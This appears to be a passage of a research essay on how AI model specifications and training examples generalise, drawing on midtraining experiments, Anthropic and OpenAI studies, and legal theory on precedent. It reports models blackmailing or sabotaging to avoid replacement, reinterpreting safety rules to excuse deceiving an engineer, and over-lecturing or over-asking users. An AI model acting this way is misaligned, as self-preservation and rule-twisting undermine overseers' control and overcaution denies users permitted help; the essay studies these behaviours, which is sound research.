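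The two models ended up with different values. The first preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese transcripts covered none of these subjects. Models trained on the documents but not the transcripts showed the values less strongly. These results are averages over four training runs.

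Affordability and love of America are both broad values, so the experiment tests which broad value a model learns, not how general the lesson is. Li and colleagues didn't try to limit a model to the narrowest lesson, for instance with a specification in which the assistant likes cream cheese for its texture and has no views about cars. An author may be able to steer a model towards one broad value rather than another but still be unable to stop it from learning a broad value.

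### Did the models learn from the cheese?

The documents may have changed what the models learned from the cheese transcripts. Or they may have taught the models to favor cheap or American things, in which case the transcripts added little. Only the first explanation would mean that an author can control what a model learns from an example.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to separate the two. They repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six open models, and calculated how much more the transcripts did for a model that had read the documents:

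*extra effect = (documents and cheese − documents only) − (cheese only − neither)*

Each term is a model's score for the value in question. A positive result means the transcripts moved the model further towards the value when it had read the documents first. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
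| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

The five results between −4.0 and +2.0 could be chance. Only Granite clearly shows the effect for both values. Llama, the model in the original experiment, shows the largest effect for America and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't have all of the original data, so these results don't refute the original finding. The test is also demanding because a model that the documents have already made strongly pro-American has little room to become more so.

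The result was clearer with larger models and an invented job, in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Another described clerks who follow a charter and choose crews by skill and fair turns, regardless of price. The fine-tuning examples were 8,192 assignments in which both methods pick the same crew.

Baines and colleagues then gave the models cases where the methods disagree. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after it was given documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after it was given documents about profit. The documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters, so model size may explain some of the inconsistency in the cheese results.

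The same examples can therefore lead a model to opposite choices, depending on which documents it has read. However, about half of the documents worked through specific assignments, so they taught the models a procedure as well as a motive for following it.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a safety problem. A model manages a company's email, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, which look nothing like this. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

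They compared the method with a baseline adapted from deliberative alignment, in which the demonstrations include written reasoning about the specification but the model reads no documents first. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Measured again | Qwen3-32B, reported | Measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
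| Original model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The figures are sound. The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 the baseline had already removed most of the misconduct.

The advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning data a developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that training on the documents first always helped. Qwen2.5 reached a similar score with about one-fortieth of the fine-tuning data. But with enough data, the Qwen3 baseline caught up, and both methods came close to zero misconduct. A developer with plenty of demonstrations might therefore gain little on this test.

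In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers added the caveat that for the agent tests they had trained finished assistants on the documents, rather than base models as the method normally requires. Another participant had worried that a model that already has an identity might treat such documents as a role to play.

The models behaved more safely in an unfamiliar setting, so they must have learned something wider than a rule about chat, but these results don't show what. A model could score perfectly because it had learned to accept replacement, to protect the people it works with, or to avoid drastic action of any kind. Suppose the agent discovers a fault in its replacement that will send ambulances to the wrong addresses. If it had learned only to accept replacement, it might keep quiet, but if it had learned to protect people, it would tell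 somebody.

### More reasons or more rules?

An author who can add a page to a specification can use it to explain the existing rules or to add more detailed ones. To compare these options, Li and colleagues used three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The second and third were about the same length, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

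Both additions reduced misconduct. The reasons did more against a fault that Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to excuse harm:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This experiment is the closest to the legal dispute, because a model that misuses a policy is choosing how to describe it. Under a rule against deceiving users, for example, an agent about to mislead an engineer might reason that the engineer isn't a user. A subrule blocks this excuse only if its author thought of engineers. But if the specification explains that people can't rely on an AI that deceives them, the excuse is hard to defend, because the engineer relies on the AI too.

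But Li and colleagues' explanations covered both why the rules exist and why the model should follow them. Explaining why the model should follow a rule could reduce excuses without clarifying the rule's scope, because a model more inclined to obey a rule will presumably produce fewer arguments for getting around it, however broadly it interprets the rule.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) later found less benefit from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they trained an open model with 20 billion parameters on three constitutions containing the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, one told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one justified them with a value. The choice of constitution made little difference.

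This weakens the case for giving reasons in general, but perhaps not for giving good ones. Khursheed and colleagues chose loyalty to America as the underlying value, so the model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason gives very little guidance on what counts as harm. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

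### Reasons inside the answers

Anthropic had a practical motive for trying the second remedy. In a test where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account, describes the company's response.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model faced temptations much like those in the tests and didn't give in. This cut its misconduct, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers while instructing the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers also resisted the temptations, but they contained more reasoning about ethics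 and values. Training on answers generated with the best set of instructions cut misconduct to about 3%.

In one of these answers, the agent could falsify the figures that will decide its future. It declines, lists its obligations, objects that the comparison is unfair and plans to raise this through the proper channels. The reasoning appears in the visible answer because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private thinking.

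Three million tokens of examples that didn't resemble the tests at all worked about as well as some 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the tests (a token is a word or part of one). In the examples unlike the tests, the user has the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. For instance, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The model suggests ways to speed up approval and leaves the limit to the people who run the grid.

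Kutasov and colleagues also checked the models' conduct more broadly, which gives better evidence about the level of generality than the test scores alone. The advice improved results on this broader check, but the scenarios close to the tests didn't. The models evidently learned a fairly narrow lesson from the scenarios, while what they learned from the advice carried over from power grids to blackmail.

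It isn't clear what the model learned. It may have learned to leave important decisions to the people responsible, or to act ethically. These lessons would lead to different answers if a manager told an agent to destroy safety records.

It is also uncertain how much the reasons mattered. Claude wrote a first draft of the advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section provided. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the first drafts alone hardly helped. The rewritten answers probably gave better reasons, but they may also have been more careful or more specific, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

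Anthropic concludes that "the reasons matter more than the actions", and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The experiments give the conclusion some support, but the perfect record adds little, because Anthropic changed other parts of its training at the same time and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after that, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

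The main tests cover only blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. These results are also not fully independent of Li and colleagues' work, because three researchers took part in both.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, reported a less encouraging result. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the right action and another on documents in which the AIs choose the wrong one. A third copy saw neither set. All three then went through further training, mostly on mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

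On multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the copy that had read the good stories first. In chat tests, the copy that had read good stories and the copy that had read bad ones mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy that had read none. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy that had read the bad stories did best. When the copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

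This wasn't a test of explaining a specification. The stories showed AIs in safety dilemmas and included the AIs' reasons for rejecting the alternative, but they didn't discuss the rules OpenAI wanted the model to follow. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the model on demonstrations that the stories could have explained. It lists knowledge of a model's specification among the things researchers should try next.

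The result should still concern authors who want to teach through stories, because if good and bad stories have nearly the same effect, the model hasn't learned the moral. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have worked by making alignment a more prominent subject.

Stories have worked better for Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about admirable AIs. Some of the stories narrated the character's thinking as it made a decision. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models that had read documents about the constitution kept their advantage through later training.

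That later training aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's aimed at mathematics and code. Either this difference in training or the content of the documents could explain why the companies got different results, and neither company varied one while holding the other fixed.

### When a few examples disagree

A developer rarely has perfectly consistent training data. Suppose a specification and its documents explain why a model shouldn't lecture people about lawful businesses, but a few contractors write answers that lecture payday lenders anyway.

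Baines and colleagues tested something like this with the shipping clerk. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones where the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model that had read about the charter then followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples follow the charter reduced the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

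Baines and colleagues found this surprising, but a sensible learner might do much the same. Profit explains all 8,192 assignments, the charter only 98% of them. A person who had read the charter might dismiss the other 2% as mistakes, but nothing in the fine-tuning data marks them that way.

The agent tests gave a milder result. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the demonstrations with answers that contradicted the specification, misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% if the model had read the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it hadn't. The documents still helped, but they didn't make the model less sensitive to the contrary examples, since the increase was slightly larger with them.

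After the 2% of contrary examples, the clerk that had read the charter still knew it and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. After training on documents about the values the model should have, early versions could list those values but didn't reliably act on them. Asking a model to explain its specification is therefore a poor way to find out which lesson it has learned.

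Explanations also don't reliably teach a rule that no demonstration illustrates. In another version of the shipping experiment, the demonstrations followed the charter but didn't illustrate two of its seven clauses, including a weekly limit on each crew's voyages. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it hadn't. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the clauses without working through a case. So worked examples seem to help inside an explanation as well as after it.

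Demonstrations can undo part of what a model has learned from reading. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, wrote documents about its eight rules, and fine-tuned models on programs that used only four of them. After fine-tuning, the largest model followed the other four rules 50% of the time, down from 75%, and the smallest model fell from 48% to 9%. If a specification has ten rules and its training examples illustrate only five, the model may follow the other five less often.

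### Can an explanation make a lesson narrower?

Most of these researchers wanted a lesson to spread beyond the examples, but sometimes an author needs to keep it from spreading too far. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable on its own, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when someone asked what 1+1 is.

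The team's explanation is that too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" teach a model to always do Y, much as models trained on bad medical advice learn to give harmful advice on other subjects too. The team then searched its data for patterns that appeared too often and found that mixing in ordinary conversations helped prevent strange behaviour.

The written explanation may also have mattered. The team got its best results from a document that explained how to weigh the values against one another and when not to follow them. But the team didn't test the effect of the explanation separately, and it had spent weeks getting midtraining to work at all.

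Training on the tobacco example carries the same risk, since the model could stop giving not only moral comments but also useful warnings about medicines. An author could write documents explaining that the example is about moral judgment, not safety information. None of these studies shows whether that would limit the lesson to moral judgment, because none compared explanations of different breadth for the same examples.

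One could run the cheese experiment again with the tobacco answer and three explanations:

- *Narrow:* everyone knows that tobacco kills, so questions about it tell the founder nothing new.
- *Mid-level:* people don't owe a model a justification for a lawful venture.
- *Broad:* people should be free to have, hear and discuss ideas.

Researchers could train each of three copies of a model on documents about a different explanation, then train all three on identical tobacco answers. They could then ask each copy for a business plan for a lawful sweetener with little-known health risks, and for a persuasive essay defending an unpopular opinion. If explanations control the level of generality, the first copy should be the most likely to question the sweetener founder, and the third should be the most likely to write the essay. Researchers should also train three more copies on the documents alone.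 They need this comparison to tell whether the explanations changed the lesson of the example or just taught the models three different opinions.

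## Should a model take a narrow rule, a mid-level principle or a broad value?

OpenAI's tobacco example could teach a model a narrow rule about tobacco business plans, a mid-level principle of helping with lawful ventures without moralising, or the broad value of intellectual freedom. Even an author who could reliably teach any of these lessons would have to choose between them.

The table applies each lesson, on its own, to four new requests. The second column is a guess at what most people would want from the model.

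| Request | Sensible answer | Narrow rule | Mid-level principle | Broad value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business plan for a casino | The plan, with no lecture | No guidance | The plan, with no lecture | Probably the plan |
| A cover letter to an arms maker | The letter, with no lecture | No guidance | The letter, if a job counts as a venture | Probably the letter |
| "Should I start a tobacco company?" | Commercial and moral considerations | No guidance | Advice, perhaps without the moral side | Both sides, including the moral one |
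| A plan to sell cigarettes without a licence | No plan, but help with getting a licence | The plan | No guidance, since the venture is unlawful | Unclear |

A model with "no guidance" falls back on the rest of the specification, or on habits from its training; it doesn't automatically refuse. OpenAI presumably wrote the example because models tended to lecture, so a model that had learned only the narrow rule might well lecture the casino founder and the job applicant. Worse, it would write the unlicensed seller's plan, just as it would for a founder in a country that bans cigarette sales.

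The mid-level principle works well for the casino and the unlicensed cigarettes, but less well for the user who asks whether to start a tobacco company. She wants advice on a decision and hasn't mentioned ethics. A model that waited for her to raise the subject would discuss margins and excise duty without mentioning that the product kills many of its customers. Arguably, the word "should" already invites moral reasons, but the principle doesn't settle whether it does.

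The broad value, intellectual freedom, gives the best answer to her question, because she can think more freely if she hears the moral arguments as well as the commercial ones. It gives only weak support for helping the casino founder and the job applicant, because writing a business plan or a cover letter has little to do with exploring ideas. A model could use it to justify either helping the unlicensed seller or discussing the black market with him but refusing to give him a plan for joining it.

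These requests are deliberately awkward, so they show what kind of mistake each lesson leads to but not how often a model would make it.

### Keeping the decision with people

OpenAI accepts that a clever enough model needs no detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, where success has an objective standard. It once told its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and later models learned to do so without the instruction. But people disagree about how to weigh a founder's freedom against harm to her customers' lungs, and OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-off a model should make.

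OpenAI adds that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all of those decisions itself. Critics can object to the wording of a written rule, and the company has to edit that wording if it changes its mind, so other people can see the change. OpenAI staff often reach consensus once they have written down a trade-off precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

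Anthropic prefers judgment to rules but agrees with much of this. Askell and colleagues write that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't require trust in the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

However, this is an argument for explicit text, which can be broad as well as narrow. "Help with any lawful business" is just as explicit as a rule about tobacco, and the public can debate it just as easily. Narrow rules also don't keep every decision with the author, because the model's habits determine what it does in any case she hasn't written about.

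A defender of narrow rules can reply that gaps in them are at least easy to recognise. If a model lectures a casino founder, the company can check its rules, find nothing about casinos and decide what to do. A model that instead extends a rule by itself may do so in thousands of conversations before anyone notices. This is fair, but it depends on someone looking for the gaps and filling them quickly.

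### Agreeing about cases without agreeing on a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for reasoning from low-level principles rather than grand ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) explains his argument while comparing legal theory with methods of training AI. Sunstein observed that people who will never share a moral theory can still agree on the outcome of a case and on a modest reason for it. He called these incompletely theorised agreements. Lawyers "need not agree on fundamental principle" to reach them, because they reason by analogy. They find a low-level principle that accounts for an earlier decision and apply it to the next case.

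The tobacco example could easily produce such an agreement. A libertarian might want the model to help because adults may take risks with their own health. A health official who wants to tax cigarettes out of existence might also want it to help, because she thinks legislatures, not chatbots, should restrict businesses. Both could accept a principle about lawful ventures, but they would disagree if asked to endorse the libertarian's idea of freedom. Agreement on the principle matters to a company whose customers have widely differing views.

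Sunstein also thinks broad principles restrain people less than they seem to. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes drew an analogy to compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein thinks Holmes was really reasoning from the public welfare, a principle general enough to justify nearly anything, without testing it against more modest principles that might have explained the earlier cases.

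Tribe and Dorf reached a similar position by a different route. They rejected both White's and Blackmun's opening descriptions of Hardwick's claim and preferred a right whose generality fell between the two.

Analogies don't come with a standard for which similarities matter, as Sunstein himself pointed out. A casino is like a tobacco company because both are legal and harmful, but an investment fraud is also like a tobacco company because both make money from people's weaknesses. More than one mid-level principle can also fit the same examples, as Barrett and Kagan showed when they drew different ones from the same poaching laws.

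Sunstein replied that general theories are no better, since they are too inflexible to balance everything people care about. He thought lawyers should trust their considered judgments about particular cases more than any theory, once they have made those judgments consistent. But in a later article on AI and analogy, he conceded that a lawyer has to ask which principle is "actually better". Caputo finds this hard to distinguish from the theory Sunstein had set out to avoid. So the mid-level principle depends on broad values, because someone choosing between "lawful ventures" and "lawful requests of any kind" will eventually have to ask what the principle is for.

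### What the hat is for

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and expects his son to learn from this. The boy can't tell which features of the act to copy, such as whether it matters which hand his father used. Hart concluded that an example needs a rule to guide its interpretation.

Ronald Dworkin also wrote about hats, and thought one should look for courtesy, the value behind the practice. The gestures that count as courteous change over time and can even reverse. Somebody can keep up with these changes by understanding courtesy, but not by only memorising gestures.

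Caputo describes how Dworkin applied this to judges. A judge starts with several theories that might explain the earlier cases. She discards any that don't fit most of the important cases, and any that fit but state no principle of justice. She then chooses the remaining theory that shows the community's law in its best moral light. The narrow tobacco rule would probably fail at the first stage because, although it fits the example, it's hard to think of a principle of justice that separates tobacco companies from casinos.

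Anthropic similarly argues in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the post announcing the constitution, that to use good judgment in new situations, models need to generalise and "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". In the constitution itself, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced senior professional, who is trusted to work without a checklist. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to write the rules itself and see where they would fail.

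For example, suppose a user has spent an hour talking about his father, who has just died of lung cancer, and then asks for a tobacco company business plan. Nobody wrote a rule about business ventures with him in mind. A thoughtful person would probably say something about the father before starting the market analysis, and wouldn't regard that as moralising.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have revised this approach. In late November 2026, its website still had the constitution by Askell and colleagues, with essentially the same opening as in January. OpenAI has moved a little closer to Anthropic's approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in October. But OpenAI kept its chain of command, and Mowshowitz found its red lines unchanged.

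The main objection to broad values is that nobody can predict how a model will apply them. Dworkin admitted that each judge would develop her own working theory, and that applying it would be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". Anthropic researchers trained a model on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity. In a passage Caputo quotes, they acknowledged that this leaves the interpretation to the AI and that the interpretation will be culture-bound.

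The comparison with a senior professional is also less reassuring than it sounds. An accountant with an odd idea of integrity harms only her own clients, whereas every copy of a model would share the odd idea and apply it in every conversation where it's relevant.

Anthropic can answer that the effects of narrow rules aren't predictable after training either. It worries that a model taught a rule without an explanation will draw a bad conclusion about its own character, and Li and colleagues' comparison of reasons with subrules gives some support for explaining rules. A developer who teaches only narrow rules may therefore know what the model will do in the cases she wrote down but have very little idea what it will do in others.

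### Two legal theories and two training methods

Caputo matches Dworkin and Sunstein to two ways of aligning models. He pairs Dworkin with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge its candidate answers against written principles during training. He compares the first stage of training, when a model absorbs patterns from a vast amount of text, to a judge's search for theories that fit the precedents, and fine-tuning on the principles to the judge's choice of the morally best theory.

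He pairs Sunstein with case-based reasoning, which works roughly like this:

1. Researchers collect a few seed cases, such as a question about protections on an internet service.
2. Experts choose a feature that might matter, such as the user's age.
3. A language model writes versions of each case that differ in that feature.
4. People decide what the right answer is in each version.
5. Another model learns from their decisions and applies the pattern to new cases.

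People may agree that a service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing why, which gives the researchers an incompletely theorised agreement.

The comparison with Dworkin is rather loose. As Caputo says, a judge rejects theories that state no principle of justice, while a model in its first stage of training absorbs almost everything. He also drafted the article in 2024, when the published principles for Claude were much briefer. The long explanations in the 2026 constitution are closer to Dworkin's idea of interpretation.

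The comparison with Sunstein is more useful here, because the experts in step 2 are choosing a direction of abstraction. Researchers could vary only the product in the tobacco example, using cigars, casinos, payday loans and then unlicensed cigarettes, and ask people each time whether the model should write the plan without comment. The product at which people change their minds would show how far the lesson extends in that direction. Researchers could then keep the product fixed and vary the task.

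Caputo objects that the experts' choice of features excludes people who think other features matter. He would have a language model generate cases more freely, so that the important differences emerge from people's decisions. That may be an improvement, but the model would have some of the influence that the experts had, because its cases would determine which differences people see.

Caputo would also combine the two methods. People would first choose principles, then decide cases that a model had generated from those principles. If people who had chosen different principles gave the same answer to a case, that answer could guide the model later. He thinks researchers would need experiments to find out which of these combinations works.

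### Would the same argument work on judges?

In January 2026, Michael Dorf, Tribe's co-author in 1990, applied Anthropic's argument to the Supreme Court. *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (Dorf, 2026) quotes the company's sentence about broad principles and suggests replacing "models" with "Justices of the Supreme Court". The sentence then becomes an argument against originalism, which Dorf describes as an effort to turn the Constitution's broad language into rules fixed by history. He put this argument to Claude, which accepted the parallel but raised three differences.

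The first was democratic legitimacy. Claude pointed out that people defend originalism as a way to stop unelected judges from imposing their values. It said the worry with an AI system is that the system will mechanically follow patterns in its training data, which have no democratic authority. That is true, but voters didn't approve Anthropic's constitution either. Legitimacy is therefore a reason to let the public criticise the text, but it doesn't clearly favour a broad or narrow reading.

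Claude also said that judges have to manage deep disagreement among citizens, while its own role is to help individuals and reflect broadly shared values. This is the least convincing of the three points. Users disagree about arms makers and tobacco, and a single model answers all of them. If it reads "care" as a reason to discourage people from making weapons, it takes a side in a political dispute.

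Finally, Claude noted that Americans can amend their Constitution through a democratic process, however difficult, while Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution without one. This difference matters most for choosing a level of generality. Americans last amended the Constitution in 1992, so a gap that a judge leaves may last for decades. OpenAI revises its Spec every few months, so a developer needs broad readings less to keep its document up to date, as long as it makes the updates.

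Dorf agreed in principle about legitimacy and democracy. But much like Siegel, he thinks that justices often use history to hide their own values, and that originalism therefore doesn't provide the restraint that would justify it. He also found Claude's answers a bit sycophantic, which is a reason to give its agreement little weight as support for his argument.

### A narrow reading can make a model bolder

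Reading narrowly sounds cautious. Whether it is depends on whether the example shows the model helping or refusing.

If a model reads the tobacco example narrowly, it may lecture the casino founder. If it reads the forged-signature example narrowly, it refuses to forge a doctor's signature but helps someone copy his landlord's signature on a reference. An instruction to read every example narrowly would therefore make the model stricter with an honest founder and more lenient with a forger.

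A narrow reading of an example can also restrict one party while freeing another. The tobacco example permits users to get a plan and forbids the model to lecture them, so reading it narrowly limits when users can get a plan and gives the model more room to lecture.

A developer who wanted a cautious model could tell it to read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. Courts sometimes read prohibitions narrowly instead, resolving doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The cautious policy assumes that refusing has no downside, but Askell and colleagues argue that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is worth accepting.

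### Stakes, authority and reversibility

If both kinds of mistake have costs, a model can compare them. Suppose it isn't sure whether an example's lesson covers a new request, and let *p* be the probability that the authors would say it does. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly applying the lesson and *M* the cost of wrongly failing to apply it. Applying the lesson has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*, which means when

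*p > W ÷ (W + M)*

In the casino case, either mistake does little harm. The model either leaves out a comment that the authors would have wanted or annoys a founder for no reason. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the model should apply the tobacco lesson whenever *p* is above 0.5.

The threshold changes a lot when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an example shows a model helping with a chemistry experiment, and a new request is for something that could poison a building. If wrongly helping is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the model should extend the permission only when *p* is above 0.99. If the example instead shows the model refusing to help make a poison, the same ratio means it should extend the refusal whenever *p* is above 0.01. So when wrongly helping could be disastrous, a model should read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly.

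This fits the view of Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who favour clear rules over judgment when errors would be severe, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. But a clear rule can still be broad. Anthropic forbids Claude to help anybody who is trying to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons with the potential for mass casualties, and that clearly covers such weapons even if they use a nerve agent that chemists haven't invented yet.

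How broadly a model should read an instruction also depends on whether users can override it. OpenAI lets users change most of its defaults, so a default that a model reads too broadly is usually easy to correct. A founder who wants to hear moral objections can ask for them. But users can't override a hard rule, so they have no remedy if the model reads one too broadly. OpenAI also says it imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. That is a reason to read hard rules narrowly. But hard rules often have the highest stakes, which is a reason to read them broadly. Authors can reduce this conflict by giving examples on both sides of a hard rule's boundary, so that the model has less to infer.

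Reversibility matters most when a model can act as well as write. A founder can throw away a plan she dislikes, but it is harder for her to back out if the model, acting as an agent, has also registered the company, signed a lease and ordered ten tonnes of leaf. Under OpenAI's guidance, models should minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible ones, while still trying to finish the task quickly and well. Mowshowitz reports that since October 2026 users can explicitly override OpenAI's guidance on side effects. The tobacco example is a good reason to write the plan without questioning the founder's morals, but it gives the model little reason to sign the lease without checking the rent with her.

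Inaction can be irreversible too. If the arms maker stops taking applications at midnight and the applicant has gone to bed, an agent that waits for her approval will miss her chance to apply.

Varying the level in this way seems right, but it requires a model to estimate probabilities and consequences before it knows how broadly to read an example. Narrow rules were supposed to spare people from trusting that kind of judgment. Specification writers could make some of these judgments in advance. OpenAI already gives each policy an authority level, and it could also add a line to each example about its scope. For the tobacco example, the line might be "Applies to any lawful product. Doesn't cover signing contracts or spending money."

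### Asking the user

A model that doesn't know how far a lesson extends can sometimes ask. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec tells models to ask for clarification when they need it, and to check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Someone who wants to send an angry email, for example, may be glad the model checked. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several.

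For the user who wonders whether to start a tobacco company, it's probably best for the model to discuss both the market and the deaths tobacco causes, in a few paragraphs each. She could then follow up on whichever she cares about.

Asking the user helps when the doubt is about what the user wants, but not when it is about what the specification was meant to say, because the user doesn't know that either. It also doesn't help when other people bear the harm, since the unlicensed cigarette seller will say that he wants the plan.

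Asking a question can also repeat the fault the example warns against. "Would you like to consider the ethics first?" is a short version of the answer OpenAI disapproves of. The model could write the plan and then offer to discuss ethics, which at least doesn't make the founder wait. A developer who trains a model to ask questions may also end up with one that asks them all the time, as Google DeepMind did.

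### A court inside the company

A model can't consult the authors in the middle of a conversation, but it could send them the question afterwards. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that developers set up internal courts to answer such questions:

1. A user flags a response with a button and a few sentences of explanation, or the model flags its own uncertainty.
2. An AI system sorts the complaints and passes on those that raise an unsettled question affecting many users.
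3. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time employees chooses which cases to hear, and members of the public may send in arguments.
4. The court publishes its decision with reasons.
5. The company uses the decision to train its next model, and current models can look it up.

Darmon and Reed draw their main evidence about levels of generality from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on the company's platforms. In over five years, the Board issued fewer than 250 decisions, while Meta made hundreds of billions. More decisions might not have helped much, because each one applied only to other posts with "identical content with parallel context". Darmon and Reed consider this limit the Board's deepest mistake. It is close to the narrowest possible reading of a precedent, and it meant the rulings hardly affected anything else.

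They expect rulings about AI to reach further, because a few well-explained examples can change how a model behaves in very different cases. Such rulings would also strengthen the case for narrow rules, since people would then be filling the gaps. A court could decide about casinos, explain its decision, and answer the argument that tobacco kills people, which OpenAI's nine-word label doesn't address. The public would discuss a particular founder and her plan, which Sunstein would expect to go better than a discussion of freedom in general.

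The proposal relies on the model generalizing the right lesson from its training, but the model may learn a different one. Graham and colleagues' models learned more from the voice of a wellness magazine than from accurate facts about food safety. A model trained on judicial opinions might learn the court's principle about lawful ventures, or it might learn to write long answers with a dissent at the end. The court would have to test the model on new requests to find out which. Publishing reasons also doesn't end disputes about scope, since the justices argued over what their own precedents stood for.

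The judges would also lack independence, because they would work for the company whose model they were judging. Darmon and Reed accept this because a ruling has to change the model's weights, which only the developer can do, and because they think outside control slowed the Oversight Board down. They suggest that later courts could include outsiders, public officials or members whom users elect. Until then, a user who suspects that a ruling was meant to help the company's sales more than to follow its constitution would have nowhere else to appeal.

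A good first case would be a user who asks whether she should start a tobacco company. OpenAI's example doesn't settle whether she is asking for moral advice, and reasonable judges could disagree. The ruling would also apply to people who ask whether to open a casino or work for an arms maker.
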